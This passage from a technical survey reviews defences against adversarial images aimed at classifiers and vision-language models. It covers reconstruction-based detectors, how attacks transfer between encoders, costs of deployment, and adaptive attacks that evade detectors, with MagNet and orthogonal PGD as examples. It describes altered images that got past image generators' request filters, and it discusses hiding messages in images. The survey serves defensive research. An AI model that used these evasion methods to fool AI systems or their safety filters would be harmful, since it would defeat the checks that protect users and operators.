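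Attacks made on a single model have also worked on related models. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on seven detectors of AI-generated images, found that attacks transferred mostly within an architecture family. For example, those made on one CLIP-based detector worked well on the others. Attacks also transferred between the VAEs of image generators. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* attacked those of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux one at a time, and each attack weakened detectors built on any of the three. Attacks on the pixels of the reconstruction transferred better than attacks on the code.

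### Attacks that move only one encoder

A basic attack often affects only the model it was made on. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports how often attacks made on one vision transformer, ViT, fooled ViT itself and nine other classifiers.

| Attack made on ViT | ViT | Nine other classifiers, range | Nine other classifiers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
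| Repeated small steps (I-FGSM) | 99.7% | 20–33% | 23% |
| BSR, a method designed for transfer | 99.7% | 80–90% | 86% |

These figures give a rough idea of how often an attack would affect both encoders. If the receiver used ViT and the detector used one of the other nine models, the basic attack would change the detector's label for about a quarter of the images, and BSR would change it for most of them. An embedding can shift without changing the label, so the detector might respond more often than these figures suggest.

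An attacker who has the receiver's weights can use the basic method, since the attack doesn't need to transfer. Attacks made with that method are also the least likely to affect a different encoder. A detector that uses a different encoder from the receiver's may therefore do worse against direct attacks on an open-weight receiver than against transferred attacks on a commercial one, even if neither attacker knows the detector exists.

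*Laundering AI Authority* gives a possible example of two encoders in one product responding differently to an attack. When the image generators accepted an altered explicit photograph and redrew it as a cartoon, the explicit content was still visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that approves requests relies on the misleading embedding, while the part that draws follows the picture's visible content. If the drawing part receives the picture through a VAE, as in Qwen-Image-2.0, the attack fooled one encoder but left the VAE's code nearly correct. A detector that computes the same-encoder score with that VAE would probably miss the attack. This is an inference, because the companies do not publish how these products work.

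Protected images, which carry perturbations meant to hinder image generators, provide a more direct measurement. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protection methods on 2,100 editing tasks, with perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the edit of each protected image with the edit of its clean original and measured the similarity in decibels. A higher value means the protection had less effect.

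PhotoGuard protects pictures by attacking the VAE's code. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, protected pictures reached 14.66 decibels with the original encoder and 16.88 with a version that Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned. Unprotected pictures processed in the same way reached 17.55, so changing the encoder removed about three quarters of the protection's effect. At a budget of 8/255, protected pictures reached 17.79 decibels, with no sign of a remaining effect.

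The two encoders had the same architecture and started from the same weights. The fine-tuning took about an hour, but it trained the new encoder to ignore random noise, so the result probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change of encoder. Switching to Stable Diffusion 2.0, a close relative, changed the similarity by at most about 0.6 decibels for each of the six methods.

The perturbation in a protected picture can also affect the detector's encoder but not the receiver's. Zhao and colleagues tested pictures protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five other editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and reported that the edits were about as good as those of clean pictures. But Xu and colleagues found that the protection method AdvDM raised the average CLIP distance between a picture and its VAE reconstruction about fivefold. A detector built on that VAE could flag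 many protected pictures that the receiver processes correctly.

### What happens when the encoder changes

No published study appears to have measured how much detection drops when the receiver's encoder is replaced and the reconstruction score is kept fixed. The size of the drop is therefore inferred from related experiments.

In the closest experiment, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026, *USAD*) tested detectors that compare the features of a batch of 50 images with those of clean images. An existing detector, SAMMD, mainly measures shifts in the average features, while their own, USAD, measures how widely the features spread and how they change when noise is added. They attacked a WideResNet-70 classifier on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The detectors used features from either the attacked classifier or a different one, ResNet-18. The table shows the percentage of attacked batches they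 flagged at a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

| Attack on WideResNet-70 | SAMMD, attacked model's features | SAMMD, ResNet-18 features | USAD, attacked model's features | USAD, ResNet-18 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 94.3 | 39.8 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 48.5 | 19.9 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.6 | 22.7 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Single step | 50.0 | 79.2 | 100 | 100 |

SAMMD lost more than half of its detections on the first three attacks when it used another model's features. But it detected the single-step attack more often, and USAD did at least as well with ResNet-18 on all four attacks. ResNet-18's features evidently changed under attacks on WideResNet-70, but often in ways SAMMD could not detect. A mismatched encoder can therefore greatly weaken one score without harming another, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two a reconstruction score would resemble.

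Testing whole batches also makes a weak response easier to detect. Averaging over 50 independent images reduces random variation about sevenfold, so a detector that judges each image separately can miss a shift that is clear in a batch. A test that compares average features, as SAMMD does, flagged 91 percent of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59 percent of batches of 20.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) studied a different kind of mismatch in *GraphRectify*. They trained a detector on the hidden layers of one classifier, then replaced the classifier and connected the detector to the new classifier's layers. The AUROC was 29.9 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier. Some connections had random weights because the classifiers' layers differed in size. But even between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, whose layers match in size, the AUROC was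 only 44.4 percent.

The attacks in this test were also designed to lower the detector's score, which may explain why the results were worse than guessing. The old detector failed because it received unfamiliar features, but a reconstruction detector with a fixed encoder G still receives familiar ones. The result shows a risk in reusing trained detectors after a model upgrade, but it does not measure how well G responds to attacks on a new receiver.

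*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* recommends building the detector on the same VAE-based structure the attacker uses. An attack made with another method might change the detector's latent code less, making it harder to detect.

### Why transfer does not guarantee an alarm

An attack that transfers from one model to another may still not affect the model a detector uses. The attacks on commercial models were made using CLIP encoders. A detector that uses one of those encoders as G should respond strongly, because the attack targeted G directly. A VAE trained to preserve appearance has much less in common with CLIP, so it may not respond even though many commercial models do.

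Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically*, basic attacks made on ViT fooled PiT, another vision transformer, 20.0 percent of the time, while attacks made on PiT fooled ViT 11.3 percent of the time. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks made on the convolutional network Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than attacks made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. So even if attacks on the detector's encoder regularly fool the receiver, the detector may not respond to attacks on the receiver. To find out, a tester has to make attacks on the receiver and measure the detector's scores on them.

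Detection also has a stricter requirement than a successful attack. A small disturbance may be enough to change the answer of a receiver near the boundary between two answers, but the detector flags an image only if its score exceeds almost every clean score. An attack could therefore disturb both encoders equally and still go undetected.

Finally, the autoencoder has to remove the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues observed that attacks on CLIP tend to leave faintly visible features in the image, and suggest that this may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well. An autoencoder may copy such features into the reconstruction, a weakness that Vacanti and Van Looveren saw in training on pixel error. The score would then barely change. If this happens, the attacks most likely to move G are also the most likely to survive reconstruction, though nobody has tested this directly.

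### Communication systems with a shared encoder

Some proposed *semantic communication* systems use the same encoder on every device. The sender transmits an image's code, z = E(x), instead of its pixels, and the receiver reconstructs the image as D(z). Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, assume that all devices share one encoder and one decoder, just as today's devices share standard coding and modulation methods. In their system, the code's format is public and the weights stay fixed after training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) describes a similar system, in which all users receive the same pre-trained model and may classify the images it reconstructs.

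Sharing an encoder rules out one kind of missed attack. If an attacker alters the picture before the sender encodes it, but the perturbation does not change E's output z, then the perturbation never reaches the receiving device and cannot harm a classifier there. But an ordinary receiver encodes the original image with its own encoder and uses the reconstruction only as a check, so the perturbation still reaches it.

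However, an attacker can target the encoder E directly, which is easier if E is public. If the attacker alters a picture of a dog so that E gives it the code of a fire engine photograph, the receiving device reconstructs a fire engine and the same-encoder score is normal. The attack affects the detector's encoder as strongly as the receiver's, but the score measures only whether the code is consistent with its reconstruction.

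Xi and Zhu consider an attacker who replaces the code during transmission. In their example, the sender transmits a picture of a cat and the receiving device reconstructs a tiger. The new code z′ has similar statistics to ordinary codes. The receiving device never had the original picture, so the only consistency score it can compute is

‖z′ − E(D(z′))‖.

If z′ is the code of a real photograph of a tiger, this is that photograph's normal score. Xi and Zhu point out that current systems cannot verify that a code is authentic or unaltered.

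A shared model also lets the attacker reuse one attack against every device. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on an image's pixels could transfer to other classifiers, but attacks on a classifier's internal activations hardly did. A code in transit resembles internal activations more than pixels, so if the devices had unrelated decoders, a code altered to attack one would probably have little effect on the others.

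*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) describes a defence that limits the size of the encoder's Jacobian, so that small changes to a picture have less effect on its code. With a shared encoder, this reduces both the harm and the detector's signal, which is usually worthwhile. With separate encoders, limiting J_F reduces the harm, but limiting only J_G weakens the detector's signal without making the receiver any less vulnerable.

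The assumption of one fixed encoder may also fail in practice. Manufacturers could release updates at different times or adapt the model to their own devices. An hour of fine-tuning was enough to change how Stable Diffusion's encoder responded to protected pictures, so two devices with nominally the same encoder may respond differently to the same attack.

### Messages that only one model can read

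Some researchers have deliberately created images that only one model should classify as intended. *Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) uses adversarial images to hide messages. The sender and recipient share a secret classifier with ten labels, one for each digit. The sender writes the message in base 10 and uses a targeted attack to make the classifier give each image the label for one digit, so a 52-bit message takes 16 images. The recipient runs the images, which look ordinary to a person, through the same classifier to recover the digits.

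The secret classifier acts as the key, so the scheme depends on the attacks not transferring. Someone who intercepted the images and had partial knowledge of the classifier recovered less than 13 percent of the message, compared with about 10 percent expected from guessing among ten labels. The intended classifier could recover up to 100 percent, even after JPEG compression. A perturbation can therefore reliably produce the intended label in one model but rarely do so in another.

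When Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial models, their results were very different from those of Ghamizi and colleagues, who optimised each image for a single classifier and chose PGD partly because it transfers poorly. Zhang and colleagues also used PGD, but they optimised each image for several encoders and varied the image during the search. So how well an attack transfers depends heavily on how the attacker makes it.

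A detector only has to flag the image as abnormal, not decode the hidden message. Even if an interceptor's classifier gives the wrong digit, it might still produce an unusual embedding. Ghamizi and colleagues found that existing tools for spotting hidden messages did poorly on their images, but those tools did not compare the embeddings of an image and its reconstruction. However, the message survives JPEG compression, so the perturbation may also survive an autoencoder, which would make such a comparison less likely to detect it.

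## Choosing which encoder the detector runs

The operator of a detector can run the receiver's own encoder, an unrelated one, or several at once. When the receiver changes, the operator can adapt an existing detector instead of training a new one. The operator can also skip detection and give the receiver the reconstruction instead of the original image.

### The receiver's own encoder

If F is the receiver's own encoder, the second-encoder score responds to any perturbation that shifts the receiver's embedding, as long as the autoencoder removes it. The operator needs the encoder's weights or at least its embeddings, which most commercial models do not provide. The extra computation is modest because the receiver has to embed the original image anyway, so the detector adds only the autoencoder and one more pass through F.

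Some detectors skip the reconstruction and use only what the receiver already computes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, studied images that make a model give harmful answers. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of the input for n pairs of adversarial and harmless inputs, and averaged the differences:

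d = (1/n) Σ (h_adversarial − h_harmless).

Their detector flags an input if its state extends past a threshold in the direction d. It was right for 83.1 percent of inputs to LLaVA and 93.5 percent of inputs to MiniGPT-4, and a check on LLaVA took 0.14 seconds. The threshold is midway between the averages for harmless and adversarial training inputs, so it doesn't hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. The published precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 9 percent of harmless inputs in one LLaVA test. In another, it flagged only 1 percent of harmless inputs but missed 57 percent of attacks.

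Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use the encoder of a CLIP-style receiver differently, comparing the image's embedding with those of a fixed set of general text prompts unrelated to the receiver's labels. An attacked image may closely match its wrong label and still have an unusual pattern of similarities to these prompts. A small trained network classifies the image using this pattern and how much it changes when the image is slightly altered.

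A detector that shares the receiver's encoder can still miss attacks. In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on attacks against a ResNet-18 classifier and tested them on attacks made on other networks. One detector measured how far ResNet-18's activations lay from those for clean images. Its AUROC was 87.7 percent for attacks made on ResNet-18 but 48.4 percent for attacks made jointly on two adversarially trained networks. The training set for a detector that uses the receiver's features should therefore include transferred attacks.

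If the detector runs the receiver's encoder, each update to that encoder requires a new threshold and, for a trained detector, retraining. An attacker who has the receiver's weights also has the detector's encoder, so the same gradients help them both fool the receiver and pass the detector.

### An unrelated general encoder

A detector with its own encoder needs no access to the receiver, and one copy can serve any number of receivers. But its encoder may barely respond to perturbations designed for a different encoder.

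Gao and colleagues tested this with a detector close to the second-encoder score. A VAE reconstructs the image, an encoder processes both versions, and a small trained network scores the differences between their activations. The receiver was always ResNet-18. The table shows the detector's AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10 with either ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28 as its encoder.

| Network the attack was made on | Detector uses ResNet-18 | Detector uses WideResNet-28 |
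|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, the receiver | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| VGG-16 or WideResNet-28 | 88.9 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 and WideResNet-28 jointly | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| Adversarially trained VGG-16 and WideResNet-28 jointly | 51.8 | 66.5 |

The different encoder scored about five points lower on direct attacks, except on CIFAR-100, where it scored higher, with 94.8 percent against 90.9. But in most of the other rows, the attacker had also used the WideResNet-28 architecture to make the images, so it was hardly an unrelated encoder. Gao and colleagues also trained the judging network on attacked images for each encoder, so it could learn to detect responses that a plain distance would miss.

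Which encoder the detector ran mattered more than whether that encoder was the receiver's own. On direct attacks, the detector's AUROC was 97.7 percent with ResNet-34, which is related to the receiver, and 96.0 percent with SimCLR, which is trained to give altered copies of an image similar embeddings. The AUROC was only 73.7 percent with MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

The strongest evidence that a detector can do without the receiver's encoder comes from A4D, which Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. A4D protects image classifiers but never runs them, and it doesn't reconstruct the image. It works as follows:

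1. CLIP embeds ten short descriptions of damaged pictures, such as "An image with corrupted pixels".
2. The operator measures how similar 200 clean images are to each description, and rescales the ten similarities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. PCA finds the direction v in which the ten rescaled similarities vary most among the clean images.
4. For a new image with rescaled similarities u, the score is u·v.

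The table gives A4D's AUROC in percent for four classifiers of small photographs. The last column gives the results of a simple comparison method that estimates image noise with wavelets and uses no neural network.

| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Wavelets, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 99.6 | 94.7 | 99.2 | 93.8 | 99.6 |
| PGD | 99.7 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
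| AutoAttack | 99.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| Repeated small steps (BIM) | 99.4 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| Square Attack | 93.6 | 95.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 70.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 78.0 | 86.3 | 77.3 | 62.8 | 50.5 |
| DeepFool | 77.6 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 63.5 | 50.1 |

The first five attacks had a budget of 8/255. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks' perturbations follow the edges of objects, while those of the other attacks look more like random noise. CLIP evidently responds to the noise. The wavelet method does too, and it performs almost as well on three of the attacks, so part of A4D's success reflects how noisy an image becomes at 8/255.

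These results show that a detector does not always need the receiver's encoder, but they cover only untargeted attacks on classifiers. None of these attacks tried to give an image the embedding of another picture, as attacks on vision-language models do. Krakover and colleagues also give no AUROC for budgets below 8/255. They chose the descriptions by how well they performed on validation images, and the plain wording "A noisy image" was useless. Since the descriptions concern noise and damage, grainy night photographs might cause false alarms. A4D is fast, though, taking 0.009 seconds per image.

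Training on attacked images can make a general encoder more accurate, but it may be less accurate on attacks it wasn't trained on. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a few trainable parts to CLIP and used it to detect attacked photographs of faces. After training on eight gradient-based attacks, it classified over 99.7 percent of images correctly. A version trained only on the single-step attack classified at least 98.3 percent correctly for six of the other attacks, but 94.5 percent for TIPIM, which disguises whose face a photograph shows.

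The gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is larger for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover part of an image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested simple classifiers that detect patches using features from general encoders. The best combination recognised familiar kinds of patch perfectly, but the most robust classifier averaged only 77 to 80 percent on unfamiliar ones.

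### Several encoders

Running several encoders lowers the chance that all of them miss an attack. The autoencoder still runs once, but each additional encoder has to process both the original image and its reconstruction.

How to combine the scores depends on how many encoders are likely to respond to an attack. Suppose a detector uses five encoders whose scores on clean images are independent and follow a bell curve, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how much an attack must raise the responding encoders' scores for the detector to catch half of such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

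| Rule | One encoder responds | All five respond |
|---|---|---|
| Average the five scores | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Use the highest score | 3.5 | 2.4 |

A detector with one encoder would need a rise of 3.1. When only one encoder responds, taking the highest score increases the required rise only slightly, while averaging more than doubles it. Averaging is better against attacks that affect every encoder, but it will help less in practice than in the table, because gravel and foliage tend to raise all the encoders' scores on clean images together.

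*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) compares an image with a picture generated from the receiver's caption. It embeds both pictures with several encoders, averages the cosine similarities and raises an alarm if the average is low. The detector needs only the receiver's text output, so it also works with commercial models. A randomised version picks the image generator and encoders at random for each check and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, to make the detector harder to attack.

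Fares and colleagues tested the fixed version on four receivers with two targeted attacks each. Using the average of five CLIP encoders, it detected 78 to 91 percent of attacked images and flagged 9 to 22 percent of clean ones. These false-alarm rates are high partly because Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

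MirrorCheck did badly against an attack on the receiver UniDiffuser when it used only the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, catching 36.8 percent of attacked images and flagging 63.6 percent of clean ones. Attacked images were on average more similar to their generated pictures (0.807) than clean images were (0.750). The attack had probably fooled ViT-B/32 itself. If an altered photograph of a dog has the embedding of a fire engine, and the caption leads the generator to draw a fire engine, the two embeddings match. Using the same encoder as the receiver can therefore be a disadvantage. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the same encoder reached 89.5 percent accuracy when Fares and colleagues used ControlNet as the image generator.

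In that test, the average of all five encoders still detected 87 percent of attacks, with 13 percent false alarms. But one encoder, RN50, was more accurate alone than the average in seven of the eight tests. Against unaware attackers, averaging is mainly useful when the operator can't tell in advance which encoder will fail.

The quality of the receiver's captions probably matters too. Against AttackVLM, a family of targeted attacks, the randomised version with ten encoders was right about 92 to 99 percent of the time for UniDiffuser and BLIP-2, but only about 66 percent of the time for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's captions of clean images also produced less faithful pictures. For comparison, Fares and colleagues ran an autoencoder detector modelled on MagNet, which was right between 51 and 85 percent of the time across the receivers they tested it on.

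MirrorCheck is slow, taking about 15 seconds per check: 5 to generate the picture and 10 to compare embeddings. Fares and colleagues report that generating the picture in 10 steps instead of 50 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse.

### Moving a trained detector to a new network

To use the second-encoder score with a new receiver, the operator only has to replace F with that receiver's encoder and recalibrate the threshold on clean images. Trained detectors are harder to transfer because they have learned patterns in one network's features, and another network's features are structured differently.

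*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the average direction in which images shift the internal states of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. The two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine at most 0.04), and a defence built on one model's direction had almost no effect in the other model.

Huang and colleagues aligned the internal states of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA with a linear map fitted on 5,000 harmless inputs. A detector moved from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA using this map still caught 77.6 percent of attacks in one test, about as many as LLaVA's own detector. But judging by its precision, it also flagged about 49 percent of harmless inputs, up from 9 percent.

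*GraphRectify*, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far presented in October 2026, adapts the detector more thoroughly. The original detector takes features from four depths of the old classifier, converts each set to 128 numbers and judges how the four sets relate. When a new classifier replaces the old one, the judging part stays frozen. New layers learn to convert the new classifier's features, followed by a correction:

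corrected = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

Here v_new and v_old are the converted features of the new and old classifiers for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Tanh outputs values between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each number by at most 0.1.

The adapted detector had an average AUROC of 87.7 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for one trained from scratch. It did worse than the detector trained from scratch when only 1 percent of the training data was available for the new classifier, at 76.4 percent against 78.9, but better when all of it was available, at 91.8 percent against 85.0. The gain was largest on house numbers, while on STL-10, a set of photographs with few labelled examples, training from scratch did better on average.

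The paper gives no AUROC for the detector on its original classifier, so we can't tell how much of its original performance the detector kept after the move. The comparison with training from scratch may also overstate GraphRectify's advantage. On two of the three datasets, the adapted detector had ten rounds of training before adaptation and five during it, while the detector trained from scratch had only five in total. Training the latter for longer might close part of the gap.

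Adaptation has two practical drawbacks. The operator has to make attacked images for the new classifier, and those images could instead be used for training from scratch. The old classifier must also keep running on every image to supply v_old, so replacing a large model with a small one saves less than expected.

### Giving the receiver the reconstruction

The operator can also pass the reconstruction D(E(x)) to the receiver and discard the original. Meng's MagNet combined this with detection by rejecting images with suspicious scores and giving the classifier reconstructions of the rest. Reconstructing every image requires no threshold or access to the receiver. The receiver then computes F(D(E(x))), so a perturbation that does not change E's output cannot harm it.

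Reconstruction also removes detail from clean images. When Gao and colleagues passed images through their VAE, the classifier changed its label for 19.8 percent of the normal images it had labelled correctly, some of which contained random noise. Of the images attacked at 8/255, 60.5 percent kept their label after reconstruction, compared with 36.1 percent at the smaller perturbation of 2/255. A changed label is not necessarily the right one, so the VAE repaired at most 39.5 percent of the attacked images at 8/255 and 63.9 percent at 2/255.

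At those rates, cleaning a million images, 100 of them adversarial, would spoil about 198,000 clean readings and correct at most about 40 attacked ones. A modern VAE would probably spoil far fewer photographs, but small lettering and fine medical detail would remain at risk. An autoencoder that preserves such details may also preserve the perturbation.

Cleaning also leaves the operator unaware that someone sent an adversarial image, so nobody can investigate the sender or notice a wave of attacks. And it creates a new weakness, because an attacker can control what the receiver gets by attacking only E, which may be public.

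Cleaning only the images the detector flags avoids most of the loss. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the autoencoder would alter about 10,000 of the million clean images instead of all of them. Cleaning would probably degrade those images more than average, because a high score often means that the autoencoder reconstructs the image poorly.

### Three deployments

When the detector must check many images, the amount of computation each encoder needs can decide the choice. The table converts published times into the number of graphics processors needed to check a million images a day. Those times come from tests with different processors and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

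| Method | Seconds per image | Processors for a million images a day |
|---|---|---|
| A4D | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' detector on LLaVA | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| One encoding and decoding by a Stable Diffusion-type VAE | 0.152 | 1.8 |
| MirrorCheck, faster setting | 1.2 | 14 |
| MirrorCheck, standard setting | 15 | 174 |

**One known receiver.** If a company runs its own copy of Qwen3-VL, the natural choice is the second-encoder score with that model's encoder as F. The company should take F from its own copy rather than from the public SigLIP-2, because Qwen's developers trained their version further. It should first check that clean images and their reconstructions have similar embeddings under F, then attack the model and measure the detection rate. The company could also run A4D, which needs little compute and does not depend on the autoencoder removing the perturbation. Limiting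 each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent would keep the combined rate at or below 0.1 percent.

If the only receiver is a commercial model with secret weights, the detector can't run its encoder. MirrorCheck can still use the model's captions, but its false-alarm rates are too high for it to be the only test on a large stream of images. It could instead recheck the images that A4D flags, but it would not catch attacks that A4D missed. If A4D flagged 1 percent of a million images, the standard version of MirrorCheck could check them with about two processors.

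Suppose a platform sends each image to five known models that use three different encoders between them. The detector can reconstruct the image once and compute a separate score with each encoder. If one encoder's score raises an alarm, the platform needs to block the image only for the models that use that encoder. Separate scores are better than an average, which could hide an attack on a single encoder.

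If an alarm from any encoder blocks the image everywhere, the encoders' false-alarm rates add up. Keeping the total at 0.1 percent allows about 0.033 percent for each of the three encoders, and confirming that rate takes about 9,000 clean images without a false alarm. A trained detector would have to be trained or adapted separately for each encoder, so scores that require only calibration are easier to maintain here.

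**Unknown receivers.** Readers of a public website may give its pictures to any AI model, including ones released later. The operator cannot run all these models' encoders or recalibrate when they change. A reasonable detector would combine A4D with second-encoder scores from a few popular encoders of different families, such as CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT, and use the highest rescaled score. MirrorCheck would need a stand-in model to write the captions, and would mostly detect attacks that fool the stand-in. Serving reconstructions to everyone would reduce picture quality for human readers, whom the attacks do not affect.

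The operator should test this detector on attacks against many models whose encoders the detector does not use. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), the success of transferred attacks varied widely between pairs of models. The operator should also examine the detection rate for each test model separately, because the average can be good even if the detector misses most attacks on one of them.

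## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector is the easiest kind to catch. An adaptive attacker designs the image to get past the detector as well as fool the model, and can often compute the image's detection score before sending anything, because the autoencoder may be public. Detectors that did well against unaware attackers have usually done badly against adaptive ones.

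### Setting up the test

The evaluator first states what the attacker knows. For a reconstruction-based detector, this covers whether the attacker has the weights of the receiver, the autoencoder and any second encoder, and whether the attacker knows the distance measure, the threshold and any random choices the detector makes.

Carlini and Wagner first test a detector against an attacker who is unaware of it, since a detector that misses these attacks will also miss attacks by better-informed attackers. They then test it against an attacker who knows everything, because if that attacker fails, attackers who know less will also fail. A test with partial knowledge is therefore worthwhile only if the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one.

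For each clean image x, the evaluator searches for an image x′ that meets three conditions:

1. No number in x′ differs from the same number in x by more than ε.
2. The receiver misreads x′.
3. The score s(x′) is no higher than the threshold t.

The threshold stays at the value calibrated on clean images. The main result is the joint success rate, the share of attempts that meet all three conditions. A joint success rate of 94 percent can mean that 94 percent of the images fool the receiver and the detector flags none of them, or that all of them fool the receiver and the detector flags 6 percent. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports this rate at false-alarm rates of 5 and 50 percent. A detector that rejects half of all clean images is impractical, so an attack that still works at the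 50 percent rate leaves the operator without a usable threshold.

A high joint success rate proves that attackers can evade the detector. A low rate is much weaker evidence that they can't, because a better search might succeed every time. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the success rate, but only for the search that was used.

Finding an image that fools the receiver and also keeps the detector's score below the threshold is harder than finding one that only fools the receiver. Evaluators often combine the two aims by minimising the sum of a loss for fooling the receiver and the detector's score multiplied by a weight λ. Bryniarski and colleagues found that this search tends to waste the perturbation budget. It may push the score far below the threshold while the receiver still reads the image correctly, or fool the receiver by a wide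 margin while the score stays too high. The right λ is unknown in advance and can change during the search, so a failed attack with one value is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

Bryniarski and colleagues' attack has two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and works only on whichever one the image does not yet meet. They used it on four published detectors that nobody had broken before. One was the Honeypot defence, which trains a classifier with planted patterns that attract attacks and make them easy to recognise. Its developers had reported that 2 percent of attacks succeeded. With the same limit on pixel changes, about 2.6/255, Bryniarski and colleagues' attack succeeded every time when the detector's false-alarm rate was 5 percent, and 93 percent of the time when it was 50 percent. The attack reduced the AUROC of all four detectors to below 50 percent.

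### What a shared encoder gives each side

Suppose the detector computes the second-encoder score with the receiver's own encoder F. For small changes, let P be the matrix that turns a perturbation δ of the image into the part that survives in the reconstruction, so that δ′ = Pδ. The harm to the receiver and the most that the attack can add to the score are then about

‖J_F δ‖ and ‖J_F (δ − Pδ)‖.

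The same Jacobian J_F appears in both quantities, which lets the detector respond to the attack. But an attacker who has the weights can compute both and look for a perturbation that makes the first large and the second small. The obvious candidates are perturbations that the autoencoder copies, for which Pδ is close to δ.

Restricting the attack in this way makes it harder. The code of Qwen-Image-2.0's VAE is a twelfth the size of the image, so to first order the reconstructions can vary in at most a twelfth of all independent directions. If P simply keeps those directions and F is equally sensitive to all directions, the restricted attack needs an L2 distance √12, or about 3.5, times as large for the same effect. The required distance would be larger if F responds mainly to fine texture, and smaller if it responds mainly to the visible content that a VAE preserves. The attacker also only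 has to bring the score below the threshold, not back to its clean value.

An attacker who knows the detector wants to harm the model that receives the image while keeping the detector's score low. If the detector uses an encoder unrelated to the receiving model's, the attacker may be able to lower the score without reducing the harm much. Sharing the encoder forces the attacker to give up more, but it also means that anyone with the receiving model's weights has some of the detector's weights.

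An attacker may not need an adaptive search to evade the same-encoder score. The dog image altered to have the embedding of a fire engine gets a normal score even though the attacker does nothing to lower it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that attacks of this type, which match the internal features of a natural image from another class, get past many detectors.

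### MagNet and its defeat

The best-documented test of a reconstruction-based detector is that of MagNet, which Meng presented in May 2017. It protected classifiers of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10 photographs with two types of detector. One type measured the pixel gap, using either the sum of the absolute differences (L1) or the L2 distance. The other measured the classifier gap, but with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities for the image, p, and those for its reconstruction, q:

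½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

Classifiers often give a single label a probability of almost 1 for both the image and its reconstruction, which hides the difference between the two. MagNet therefore divided the classifier's logits by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities.

Meng relied on the detectors to catch large perturbations and on an autoencoder, the *reformer*, to remove small ones from the images that passed.

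Meng never claimed that MagNet could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it. When the attacker optimised images against the reformer, every image fooled the classifier. Meng argued that this was unavoidable, because a classifier with a defence in front of it is still a classifier, and any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. The defence would have to make those examples hard to find.

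The proposed way to do this was to train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or even each image. Training minimised

Σᵢ MSE(x, Aᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(Aᵢ(x), Ā(x)),

where Aᵢ(x) is the reconstruction from the i-th autoencoder, Ā(x) is the average of all the reconstructions and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first sum rewards faithful copies, and the second rewards autoencoders for differing from one another. Against an attacker who knew everything except the weights, the random choice raised accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images from 0 to 80 percent.

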